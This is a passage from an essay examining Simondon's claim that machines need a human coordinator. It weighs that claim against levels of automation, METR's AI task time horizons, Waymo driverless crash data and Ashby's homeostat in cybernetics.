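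The organisation engineer is a less obvious choice than Simondon made it look. In French, *organisation scientifique du travail* referred to the methods of Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who timed workers' movements and told them how to move. An organisation engineer might therefore be responsible for the fixed daily gestures that, in Simondon's view, kept the worker from understanding the machine. By his own criteria, a maintenance electrician looks like a better candidate, because she works on many machines, opens them up, and has to know how a fault in one affects the next. His argument against the worker applies only to people who stay at one machine. He offered no evidence that long practice dulls even their understanding, and someone who has run the same loom for twenty years may hear a worn bearing before any engineer does.

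### Whether coordination is command by another name

A conductor still commands the orchestra, because he chooses the tempo and a cellist who prefers another has to give way. He may listen closely to the players, as a good general listens to his scouts, but exchanging information with them doesn't require him to share his authority.

This objection can draw on Simondon's own philosophy. He rejected the idea that making something means imposing an active form on passive matter, and he traced that idea to a social relation. As Reigeluth quotes him, the form is what the person in command has thought and must express in his orders, and it is "that by which he governs". A program that restricts a calculator's margin of indeterminacy looks very much like such a form, because somebody thinks of it in advance and the machine carries it out.

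In Simondon's defence, Lamarre (2012), in *Humans and Machines*, stresses Simondon's statement that the human being has a role between machines "rather than over and above them". Lamarre takes this literally, as part of a general refusal of hierarchy that also treats technical activity as equal to scientific thought. The generators fit this reading fairly well, because the engineer had to start from what each governor could do and couldn't simply impose a result. Simondon also claims only that the human being makes machines compatible *more than* he governs them, which implies that he still governs them to some extent.

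This is a reasonable answer as far as the machines are concerned, and nobody has explained how giving orders to a generator would wrong it. The objection is more serious when it concerns people. Whoever sets the speed of a conveyor also sets the pace of everyone who works beside it, and an airport controller directs pilots as well as aeroplanes. Simondon's "society of technical objects" includes a coordinator and machines, but he says little about the other people present. Reigeluth makes a related criticism of Simondon's treatment of the workers who broke looms. He argues that they broke the machines to fight back against the owners, and not necessarily out of contempt for the machines. If a better coordinator had adjusted those looms, the owners would have had just as much power over the weavers.

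### A role for a few engineers

Simondon would have disliked the idea of handing machines over to an elite, though he can seem to do this because very few people are organisation engineers. In the same introduction, he attacked the technocrat's wish for unconditional power and connected it with the worship of machines. He also wanted schools to teach everyone the basic patterns of regulation. *Introduction to Simondon* says that his 1965 essay "Culture and Technics" restates the political motive behind both theses, with a social pedagogy meant to bring technology back into culture. In a German article, Schmidgen (2012) finds an explicitly political programme in the book on technical objects. The programme culminates in a demand for human representatives who would give technical objects more weight in culture.

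These replies show that Simondon didn't want a closed caste, but they don't quite answer the objection. If every child learned to read an orchestral score, an orchestra would still have only one conductor. General education could let other people judge whether the coordinator is doing the job well and argue with him if he isn't. For that they would also need some power to replace him, which knowledge of feedback doesn't provide. Representing machines also doesn't make the coordinator a representative of the people who work with them.

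### Whether the coordinator has to be human

Simondon wrote that machines need a coordinator as musicians need a conductor. But Persimfans, an orchestra founded in Moscow in 1922, performed symphonies for ten years without one. The players shared the work of coordination by sitting where they could see one another and rehearsing a great deal. Simondon could reply that each player was human, knew the piece and could hear the whole orchestra, so every player acted as a conductor. That reply is fair, but it leaves open whether machines could ever share the work in the same way, as designers of AI agents now hope.

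Simondon claims both that a group of open machines needs a person in order to work and that it should have one, but he doesn't separate the factual claim from the normative one.

The factual claim is true if it means that somebody has to build the machines and choose their first settings, but this is just as true of a musical box. If it means that a person must always be present, as "permanent" suggests, it is false of many ensembles. The generators can share their load for months without anyone touching the governors, and television makers replaced the viewer's "hold" knob with a circuit. The claim is most plausible for situations the designers didn't foresee. When a new kind of machine joins the network, or the old settings stop working for an unknown reason, somebody has to work out what the problem is before anyone can solve it. Simondon thought only a living being could do this, a view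 that depends on his quarrel with cybernetics. Even if he was right about the machines of 1958, engineers keep learning to foresee more situations.

Apart from the few lines on calculators, Simondon's evidence also leaves out computers, the kind of machine best suited to coordinating other machines. He therefore couldn't show that no machine would take on that role. Alioui (2025), in *Penser le « numérique » avec Gilbert Simondon*, set out to explain why a philosopher so interested in machines completely ignored computing and the development of software.

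Simondon sometimes protected the factual claim by building the norm into his definitions. In the sentence Lamarre quotes, a *true* technical ensemble requires a human being working between the machines. If an unattended network runs well, a defender can always say that it isn't a true ensemble. But then the claim is no longer a prediction about how machines will perform, and it needs another justification.

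The introduction does give another reason. Simondon argued that leaders govern a world of people and machines with ideas that come from work with hand tools, and that most of them have never done even that work. He contrasted them with Cincinnatus, the Roman who, according to legend, was ploughing his field when messengers offered him supreme power. Because the leaders' ideas are outdated, information about how people and machines live together doesn't reach them in a form they can use. A person who understood the machines could provide it. This argument doesn't depend on whether the machines can run by themselves, since an automatic power network might deliver electricity without a fault while nobody in the government or the company knew how to change what it did.

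But the argument supports a narrower role than the conductor's. To explain a network to a government, a person has to understand how it works and be able to examine and alter it, but doesn't have to adjust it hour by hour. Simondon would probably have answered that people lose this understanding once they stop working among the machines. If so, there is a practical reason to keep a person in the ensemble, even if the owner has to accept somewhat less accurate margins than a circuit could set.

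## The case for full automation as the measure of progress

Simondon attacked people who rank machines by how automatic they are, but he named hardly any of them. Many engineers and managers of his time wanted machines to run without people. He accused them of worshipping machines, but most had more practical reasons. They held that a machine is better the less human help it needs, a view that can be called the automatist position.

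### Advocates of automation in the 1950s

The American consultant John Diebold did much to popularise the idea of a factory that runs itself. He led a group at Harvard Business School that asked whether makers of separate products could automate as oil refineries had. According to BusinessWeek's *How a Robot Factory Would Work* (1951), the group concluded that it would be difficult, partly because machines weren't flexible enough to handle several functions. Simondon made a similar complaint seven years later. But Diebold treated inflexibility as a problem to solve on the way to the automatic factory, whose arrival he announced in the title of his book, *Automation, the advent of the automatic factory* (1952). *Automated manufacturing planning* mentions his early example of a flour mill that Oliver Evans built near Philadelphia in 1784, where machinery moved the grain from one stage to the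 next.

Philip Marvin came closer to the attitude Simondon disliked. In the magazine *Automation* in April 1954, he described how an operations analyst sees the factory worker. Dissent's *The CIO Faces Automation* quotes the passage, in which the analyst finds that manufacturing doesn't call for creative ability and that "man's creative desire is a troublesome factor" when workers act on it and ignore their instructions. Simondon took almost the opposite view of his coordinator, who is useful because he keeps inventing while the machines run.

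The French science writer Pierre de Latil, who published a popular book on cybernetics in 1953, is a less suitable target for this criticism from Simondon, because he didn't admire machines for following a fixed course. He admired small electronic robots because he couldn't predict what they would do, and he thought ordinary automata were too uniform to resemble anything alive.

In 1958 James Bright, also at Harvard, gave up trying to define automation and instead divided production technology into 17 levels. The scale starts with hand labour, moves up to machines that select the right action without a person, and ends with machines that correct their own work or anticipate what it will need. The machines at the top respond to information, so Simondon would have called them open. He and Bright would have agreed about many particular machines, but Bright's scale rises as the worker's part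 gets smaller, while Simondon wanted the best machines to have a person among them.

### From levels of automation to time horizons

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remote-controlled undersea vehicles, introduced the best-known scale, which has ten levels. At level 1 the person does the whole task. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it recommends one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the person may or may not carry out. At level 5 the computer acts once the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 upwards it does the job first, and the levels differ in how much it reports to the person afterwards. At level 10 the computer determines whether to do the job and whether to report it to anyone.

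The scale describes who makes a decision, not how good the decision is, though a scale from 1 to 10 is easy to read as a score. A computer that acts without consulting anyone is at level 10 even if it steers the vehicle into a rock. Sheridan's group preferred modest computer aids over full automation for the time being, with a person keeping the higher-level planning and decisions, because reliable autonomous undersea robots didn't exist.

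The same has happened with cars. SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, explains the upper levels in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but a driver has to stay alert and ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching in specified conditions but must take over on request. A Level 4 car does all the driving in certain conditions without supervision. A Level 5 car would do so in all conditions, but none exists.

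Definitions of advanced AI also refer to how much a system does unaided. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a more exact measure called the time horizon. It estimates how long skilled people take to complete each task in a set, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks on its own. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts.

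METR estimated in January 2026 that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a task-completion time horizon of about three and a half minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updated in May 2026, reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In March, it had corrected a modelling error that had raised some recent values by up to about a fifth.

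A 16-hour horizon means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person 16 hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work unattended for 16 hours. If a job consisted of five such tasks with independent outcomes, the model would complete all five about 3% of the time (0.5<sup>5</sup>).

### Arguments for removing the operator

The simplest argument is that people are slow, inconsistent and easily tired. The American Planning Association's *Automation and Urban Planning* explains that firms install automatic equipment because it does certain tasks "far more rapidly and accurately and often more economically" than operators. An operator who works very well at ten in the morning may work poorly at four the next morning. Simondon's coordinator is an alert expert, but the person on the night shift may be neither alert nor an expert, so it is unfair to compare an actual machine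 with his coordinator.

Automatists can also argue that every intervention points to a defect, because somebody has to step in only when the machine meets a situation its designers didn't provide for. Viewers who turned the "hold" knob on an old television probably thought they were fixing the picture, and few are likely to have regretted losing the knob once a circuit made the adjustment.

Automation also saves money. A socialist newspaper article in the Marxists Internet Archive reports that, according to a Ford spokesman, labour savings would repay the whole cost of modernising the company's Cleveland plant in the first year. At Buick, one machine costing about $350,000 had replaced 17. The newspaper had a political reason to stress lost jobs, but the companies boasted of the same thing. Packard's new engine lines, which the trade press called fully automatic, still had one operator at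 a control panel. Removing the last worker matters much less to a manufacturer than cutting the number from dozens to one.

Simondon could accept all this as economics, but the argument from absent operators is harder for him to set aside because it concerns what a machine can do. An undersea vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second. At 3 kilometres from the ship, its warning of an obstacle takes 2 seconds to reach the operator, and the order to stop takes another 2 to come back. A vehicle that can stop by itself can work in places where one that waits for orders would crash. On land, a blind person who lives alone may have no driver available. Waymo, the American driverless-taxi company, quotes officers of the National Federation of the Blind of Texas and the Epilepsy Foundation Texas who welcome its cars for this reason.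 Companies select favourable endorsements, but the benefit is plain enough. In these cases, doing without an operator gives the machine more uses, whereas Simondon claimed that making a machine automatic reduces them.

A low count of interventions may only show that the task is easy, though. A car on a closed track may go for years without human help, and a musical box needs only winding. An automatist therefore has to measure the range of situations a machine can handle as well as how rarely it needs help. The SAE scale does this at the top, where Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in covering all conditions. METR does it by grading tasks by length. This makes the automatist position much stronger and brings it closer to Simondon's, since a machine can handle many situations only if it responds to the differences between them. The two positions still differ on whether a person should be there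 as well.

### Driverless cars against human drivers

Driverless taxis are the best public test, because regulators require their operators to report crashes and people drive the same streets. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has published more data than any competitor. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel. It compares the rates of eleven types of crash with human benchmarks based on police-reported crashes and state estimates of miles driven. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports the main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. The study passed peer review, but Waymo designed it and supplied the mileage.

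The company has since updated the comparison with the same basic method. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in five urban areas, and Waymo gives these rates:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
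| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

At the human rate, 271.3 million miles would have produced about 1,023 injury crashes. Waymo's cars had about 182, regardless of fault, so the company reports 841 fewer. They had about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with 58 at the human rate.

Waymo raises the human injury benchmark because American drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark falls to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is about 74% lower instead of 82%. The airbag comparison doesn't use this adjustment.

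IIHS ran a stricter independent check. Its researchers took the crash reports that driverless-car companies had filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases in which the automation wasn't engaged. They then read the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. For the comparison with human drivers, Collision Repair Mag gives counts of 64 crashes in almost 50 million driverless Waymo miles and 900,509 in about 222 billion human-driven miles. Waymo's rate was roughly 1.3 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.1.

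The IIHS results varied a lot by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers at the four-city average would have had about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would have changed the result greatly. For crashes with injuries, the overall reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure. IIHS made its own judgements but had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and descriptions of the crashes.

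The cars have reduced some kinds of crash much more than others. At intersections, Waymo counts 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end collisions, which make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, the numbers are 88 and 169. In most of these, another driver probably hit the Waymo from behind. In *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, Waymo's rate of hitting the car ahead was 91% below the human rate, but its rate of being hit from behind was only 40% below.

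Empty cars complicate the injury figures because they have no occupants to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort federal reports on driverless crashes from several companies and found that about half involved an unoccupied driverless car. Among crashes that met a common severity threshold, 28% of the driverless ones caused an injury, against 66% of the human ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only cars with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. This calculation covers how often a crash causes an injury, not how often crashes happen, so it doesn't mean that 42% of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes per mile disappears. Waymo points out that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in its car, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

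Another doubt is whether "human drivers" are the right comparison, because the benchmark includes old cars and drunk drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars, cites a study that answers the concern about old cars. Over 25.3 million Waymo miles, bodily-injury insurance claims were 92% lower than for human-driven vehicles in general, and still 90% lower than for the newest ones, which often have features such as automatic braking. Nobody has an equally good comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because no public source records how many miles they drive. The actual mixture of drivers is the relevant comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, but it is too low a standard for showing that the machine drives better than a competent person.

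The evidence also does not count deaths separately. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so 271 million miles is too few for a reliable comparison, as Waymo acknowledges. Both comparisons exclude freeways, and neither adjusts for time of day. It rarely snows in the cities in Waymo's data.

These results are specific to Waymo and shouldn't be credited to Level 4 automation in general. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover compared companies in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than human Uber drivers, whereas those of General Motors' subsidiary Cruise crashed much more often. The samples were small, about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. But both companies ran cars without drivers, so if the degree of automation were enough to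 rank machines, their cars should have had similar crash rates.

### Mapped streets and remote staff

Simondon never saw driverless cars, so a reply in his terms has to apply his ideas to them. It could begin by pointing out that a Waymo is an open machine because it responds to cyclists it has not encountered before. But advocates of full automation also want taxis to respond to cyclists, so this point does not count against their view.

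A better reply for Simondon is that the cars drive only on urban roads that somebody has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). A person who learned to drive in Phoenix can rent a car in Norway and reach a village in the snow. The driverless car crashes less partly because its owner restricts where it may go. Simondon held that automatism sacrifices possibilities, in this case the possibility of driving on most of the world's roads.

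When a Waymo car encounters a confusing scene, it can contact a remote worker for more information about its surroundings. Waymo says this assistance has helped it expand safely, and cites an outside audit that found the cars autonomous by the industry's standards. For example, if a lorry is blocking a narrow street and the car can't tell whether it is parked or about to move, the worker looks at the scene and tells the car which it is, but the car does the driving. In Simondon's vocabulary, the worker interprets the world to a machine. The crash rates therefore describe cars with remote help available, and can't show how the cars would perform without it.

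But this is only a small part of the coordinator's job, since the worker responds to a request from one car and doesn't adjust the machines to one another. Companies also differ in what their remote staff do. Jang found that Cruise listed a remote operator in its federal reports where Waymo listed none, and noted that such an operator might have been steering, which would mean the car still had a human driver.

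The automatist answers that both limits are temporary. In 2022, Waymo offered driverless rides to the public only in Phoenix and San Francisco. By the summer of 2026, anyone could hail one in more than ten cities, and Waymo was preparing to carry passengers in Denver, where it snows. It was also about to begin driverless tests on freeways in Dallas and had plans for London, Munich and Singapore. Crash rates have stayed low so far as the service has grown. IIHS had too few miles in Austin to conclude anything, but Waymo's own data now cover 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. This is good evidence that cars that work in one warm American city can work in another, but weaker evidence that they can handle winter in Munich.

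There is less evidence that the calls are becoming rarer. Waymo's public safety data cover crashes and miles, not requests for remote help. It would be surprising if the rate per mile hadn't fallen, because the company can use each difficult scene to improve the software. Even so, the amount of human work could grow. If cars call once every 100 miles and drive a million miles a week, the staff answer 10,000 calls. If calls become ten times rarer while the cars drive twenty times as far, the staff answer 20,000. (These numbers are invented.)

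An automatist can reply that the total is the wrong thing to count. Passenger lifts once had operators, and most now have a button that connects a trapped passenger to somebody in an office. A large city may employ quite a few people to answer those calls, but few people would say that lifts need a human coordinator. Whether driverless cars end up like lifts depends on how often they meet situations that are new even to a system that has driven hundreds of millions of miles. The rate at which the cars call for help in Phoenix, where they have been driving longest, would be a fair test. The automatist is right about taxis if that rate keeps falling towards zero, but if it levels off because roadworks, floods and street parties keep producing new problems, the taxis will still need people to answer their calls.

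## Cybernetics and the likeness of automata to living beings

Simondon thought machines would always need people to work out what a problem is, because only a living being can do this before solving it. Today, when a driverless taxi signals for help, someone in an office has to work out what kind of scene the car is in. The cyberneticians gave the best reasons of Simondon's time for doubting his view. They argued that one theory could describe how a cat catches a mouse and how a torpedo hits a ship, and one of them built a machine that recovered from disturbances he hadn't thought of when he designed it.

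### Purpose as a kind of behaviour

Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the theory to anti-aircraft gunnery. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. If the aircraft flies at 150 metres a second and the shell takes 10 seconds, the gunner has to aim 1,500 metres ahead.

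With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they turned this work into a general account of purpose. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study any object by how it and its surroundings affect each other, ignoring how it is built. They called its behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, such as contact with a target. A torpedo that steers towards a ship is purposeful in this sense. A clock isn't, because although somebody made it for a purpose, its hands aren't heading for any final position.

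Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow kept the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the remaining error is used to correct the next movement. A snake striking at a frog has a goal, but the strike isn't teleological because it is over before signals about the frog's movements could reach the snake's muscles. A cat chasing a mouse uses feedback and also predicts, since it runs towards where the mouse is about to be.

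Their most persuasive example was medical. A patient with a damaged cerebellum, a part of the brain behind the brainstem, may seem well at rest. But when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. A machine that over-corrects swings in the same way. If it is 10 centimetres to the left of its target and moves two and a half times as far as it should, it ends up 15 centimetres to the right, and its next correction takes it 22.5 centimetres to the left. From this comparison, Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback, a hypothesis that physiologists could then test.

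Wiener (1948) named the new field in *Cybernetics*. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, a summary by a cybernetician, describes the problem in both organisms and machines as one of signals in closed paths. It treats energy as irrelevant because information is what travels around the circuit.

### How the homeostat finds its settings

A thermostat corrects the temperature of a room by a rule that never changes. In the late 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could change its own rule. It consisted of four identical units, each with a magnet on a pivot, and it worked like this:

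1. One magnet swings away from its central position. A wire attached to it dips into a trough of water with a voltage across it, so the swing changes the voltage that the wire picks up.
2. The unit converts that voltage into a current roughly proportional to the swing and sends it to the other three units.
3. In each of them, the current passes through controls that determine which way it pushes the magnet there, and how hard.
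4. If the controls of the four units suit one another, the pushes cancel the swing and all the magnets return to the centre. If they don't, the magnets swing further.
5. When a magnet has swung about 45 degrees, a relay closes and a switch steps to a new set of controls. It goes on stepping until the magnet comes back.

Each switch had 25 positions, whose values Ashby took from a table of random numbers. Four switches therefore gave 25<sup>4</sup> = 390,625 combinations.

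The process is easiest to follow in a single unit whose current acts on its own magnet. In an example with invented numbers, the current pushes the magnet back by half its deviation at every step, so a deviation of 10 degrees shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. If somebody reverses the wires, the current pushes the magnet outwards, and the deviation grows from 10 degrees to 15, 22.5, 33.8 and 50.6. By then the relay has closed and the switch has moved to a new position. If that position happens to reverse the push, the magnet returns to the centre. When Ashby tried this on the real machine, the first new position worked. He reversed the wires again, and this time the switch passed three bad positions before it stopped at a good one.

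He also joined two of the magnets with a thin glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication he had thought of only after building the machine. The magnets ran out of control until the switches reached settings that worked with the fibre in place. When he lifted the fibre off, the machine became unstable again, because its new settings depended on it.

Ashby called the homeostat ultrastable and explained the word with a comparison, which Principia Cybernetica Web reproduces. If a mechanic connects an ordinary automatic pilot backwards to an aeroplane's ailerons, the flaps that control its roll, the automatic pilot will make every roll worse until the aeroplane crashes. A homeostat connected the same way would also make the roll worse at first, but once the roll was large enough to start its switches, they would step through settings until one levelled the aeroplane.

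The homeostat's ability to reach stability with four magnets and some switches is impressive, but its blind search severely limits it. Suppose stability requires several switches to be right at once, and each is right half the time. With four switches, the machine needs 16 trials on average. With 40, it needs about a trillion, or some 35,000 years at one trial a second. If each switch could settle separately, 40 switches would need only about 80 trials. A large homeostat is therefore practical only if its problem divides into parts, and the machine cannot divide the problem itself.

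### What Simondon took from Wiener

Simondon criticised cybernetics, but he had also hoped to take part in it. In 1953 he tried to form a cybernetics study group and invited the philosophers Louis Althusser and Michel Foucault, though *Sobre la lectura y conceptualización simondoniana* (2019) reports that nothing came of the plan. He rarely named the people he had learned from. A commentary on Simondon and Le Moyne's *Entretien sur la mecanologie* (2009), an interview from 1968, points out that Wiener was an exception.

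Simondon took from Wiener the idea of a science of operations that crosses disciplines. Such a science studies what a system does and then looks for the same operation in systems made of other materials. In *Technical Mentality*, Simondon named cybernetics and Descartes' mechanism as two ways of understanding the world that came from technology and had a "latent power of universality". He thought such schemas could apply to living and inert things, human or not, and his favourite example was regulation.

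In 1962 Simondon helped organise a conference on the concept of information at Royaumont, north of Paris. Monoskop's *Le concept d'information dans la science contemporaine* (1965) lists the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot and the biologist André Lwoff among those present, along with Jean Hyppolite, who had supervised Simondon's main thesis. Wiener also attended, and Simondon introduced his talk. Sunseri (2023) finds it curious that Simondon's own paper, on amplification, is missing from the proceedings. Simondon appears there only in a short summary of a discussion that followed another speaker's talk. The paper was published posthumously, in French in 2010 and in English in 2025 as *Amplification in Information Processes (1962)*.

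### Like behaviour in unlike things

In his book on technical objects, Simondon accused cybernetics of assuming at the outset that living beings and self-regulating machines are identical. It had singled out automata from other machines by their behavior, which he thought was as misleading as classifying machines by their use. *Genesis of the Technical Object* gives the example of a pendulum clock, whose driving mechanism resembles a winch, and an electric clock, which resembles a doorbell. Nobody could discover this by looking only at the hands. By the same reasoning, nobody can learn what a cat is from the fact that it homes in on a mouse as a torpedo homes in on a ship.

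The point is sound, but Rosenblueth and colleagues had already accepted it. They deliberately left structure out, and wrote that studying it reveals "deep differences" between organisms and machines. A television receiver of their day scanned a picture point by point, at about 20 million points a second, like a retina with one cell. The human eye has over 120 million receptors working side by side, and even the fastest nerve fibres carry only about a thousand impulses a second. Rosenblueth and colleagues claimed that the same broad classes of behaviour occur in organisms and machines, and that no difference of kind had appeared *so far*.

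Simondon's objection works better against cyberneticians who went further, such as the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who thought organisms simply were very complicated machines. According to Lamarre, Simondon admired Wiener but thought his theory was dangerous, because blurring the line between animals and machines would end up reducing people and society to machines.

Simondon also used biological comparisons, describing engines as having lineages, like species. Barthélémy (2015), in *Life and Technology*, defends him by distinguishing analogy from identity: a machine approaches the model of the living being but never becomes one. Simondon also compared how machines and organisms come into being, whereas the cyberneticians compared what finished ones do. His position is consistent, but the comparison is still open to objection, because engines don't reproduce. Each engine is connected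 to the next only through an engineer who has studied the earlier one.

For the question of the human coordinator, what a machine is may not matter much unless it eventually affects what the machine can do. If a device keeps two generators in step as well as a technician does, the lights stay on whatever the device is made of. Simondon thought that the difference in being between machines and living beings does eventually affect what machines can do, and he gave three reasons.

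### Coherence and self-repair

Simondon argued that a machine only tends towards the coherence that a living being has from the start. *Genesis of the Technical Object* illustrates this tendency with engine cooling. In an air-cooled engine, heat escapes as a direct effect of running. A water-cooled car engine needs a pump, which it drives with a belt. If the belt breaks, the engine keeps producing heat but the water stops circulating, and evaporation protects the engine for only a few minutes. Simondon called this kind of cooling semi-concrete, because it depends partly on a separate system that can fail by itself. An animal isn't assembled from separate systems in this way; the muscles that move it, for example, also keep it warm.

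But living bodies aren't always economical either. The nerve to a giraffe's voice box runs down the neck, passes around an artery near the heart and climbs back up, covering several metres to connect places a short distance apart. An engine designer would want to remove that detour. Simondon could reply that coherence is different from economy. The giraffe grows, feeds and heals with its nerve as it is, and nobody had to make its organs compatible. This is a good reply, but it changes the question from how closely the parts fit together to who or what fits them together.

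Georges Canguilhem, who had taught Simondon, distinguished organisms from machines in his 1952 essay "Machine and Organism". Descartes had explained animals by comparing them to machines. Canguilhem replied that this explains very little, because a machine presupposes a living being who built it for some purpose. An organism builds, maintains and repairs itself, whereas a machine needs someone else to do these things. Organs can also take over one another's work. If a surgeon removes one kidney, the other grows and does more. Canguilhem therefore explained machines in terms of life. "Tools and machines are kinds of organs," he wrote (quoted in Lamarre). In Lamarre's view, Simondon took this idea from Canguilhem and radicalised it.

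Canguilhem treated an organ's ability to serve several functions as a mark of life, but Simondon thought machines acquire something like it as they improve. His example was the cooling fins on an engine, which also came to serve as ribs that stiffen the cylinder head. However, a designer gave the fins those two functions, and they can't take on a third when another part breaks, so Canguilhem's test is harder for a machine to pass than the example suggests.

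The homeostat passes part of this test. In one trial Ashby reversed the effect of the second unit on the third. The switches stepped until they had reversed the effect of the first unit on the second, which cancelled the change. One part of the machine had made up for a fault in another without any instructions for that particular fault, though the machine couldn't have replaced a burnt-out valve.

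In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave Canguilhem's idea a stricter form, which they called autopoiesis, or self-production. They defined a living system as a network of processes that keeps producing its own components and boundary. A cell, for example, makes the membrane that holds in the molecules that make the membrane, whereas a car factory makes cars and depends on other factories for its machine tools. No machine Simondon knew met this definition, which supports his distinction between machines and living beings. But Maturana and Varela called living systems autopoietic *machines* because their definition concerns organisation, not material, so an engineered system that produced itself in this way would also meet it.

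Barthélémy adds another argument on Simondon's side, that a machine functions only because a living being made it. Machines do originate this way, but we can infer little from that about what they can do once they are built. For example, a calculator can get a sum right that its maker would have got wrong.

### Stored records and living memory

Simondon starts his comparison of human and machine memory with recordings. A magnetic tape records speech and noise equally well, and what is already on it doesn't affect how it records what comes next. People remember material much better when it has a form they recognise than when it is disordered. Chess masters, for example, can rebuild a position from a real game after looking at it for a few seconds, but do little better than beginners when the pieces are placed at random.

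He explained this by saying that in a machine the code and the content stay separate, whereas in a living being the content becomes code. For example, a child who has spent months learning what letters stand for can't look at a street sign without reading it, because something she once had to remember has become part of how she sees. On this account, living memory changes both its contents and the person remembering.

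The homeostat is a fair test because its switches preserve a trace of the past. Suppose a switch has stopped at position 7. An experimenter reverses a wire, and the switch steps on until it finds that position 12 works. The experimenter then restores the wire. Position 7 would work again, but if position 12 now fails, the switch moves on to 13 and continues until it reaches a stable position. Its earlier success at 7 does not shorten the search. Simondon discussed the homeostat by name and correctly observed that when it switches, nothing remains of its earlier form, as if a new machine had taken its place.

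Even *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that Ashby himself compared with the homeostat, can do better than the machine. When an experimenter directs a cloud of coloured grains at it, the animal first bends aside, then reverses the current of water that brings the grains, and finally pulls back into the tube it lives in. Up to this point it resembles the homeostat, in that one response follows another until something works. But when it comes out and meets the grains again, it skips the first two responses and pulls back at once.

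Rosenblueth and colleagues would not have been troubled by this. They expected a robot built from the parts of 1943 to have only rudimentary learning and memory, but they attributed this to the engineering of the day. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, soon proved them right. During the 1950s he wrote a draughts program that adjusted the weight it gave to features of the board as it played. Its past games affected how it judged new positions, so in a modest sense content had become code. Simondon's contrast describes tape recorders well, but by the time his book appeared it was no longer true of every machine.

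Simondon wanted to couple human and machine memory rather than conclude that the machine's was worse, because a tape keeps what a person would lose. For example, a recorder in a power station might log the network's speed every second for a month, keeping more figures than anyone could remember. An engineer reading the log could make those figures useful by noticing that the speed dips at six on weekdays, when people come home and start cooking.

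### Who sets the problem

The coordinator's job depends mostly on Simondon's remaining reason, that a living being can change the terms of a problem while a machine works on the terms it has been given. Strictly, he held that a machine has no problems, only data that affect its operation. A problem lies ahead, and a living being solves it by reshaping the forms in which the problem first appeared. The homeostat doesn't do this, because it reacts to a deviation that has already happened and its next setting isn't aimed at anything.

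Simondon chose Ashby's homeostat, one of the most sophisticated machines of his time, so it isn't quite fair to charge him with criticising only the simplest automata. Defenders of Ashby can still point to what Di Paolo (2006) calls double feedback. One loop runs between the machine and its surroundings, as in a thermostat. The other runs through what Ashby called essential variables, such as the temperature of an animal's blood, which must stay within limits for the system to survive. When one goes outside its limits, the second loop changes the settings of the first. The homeostat therefore changes how it responds to its surroundings, and Simondon's description makes it sound more like an ordinary regulator than it is.

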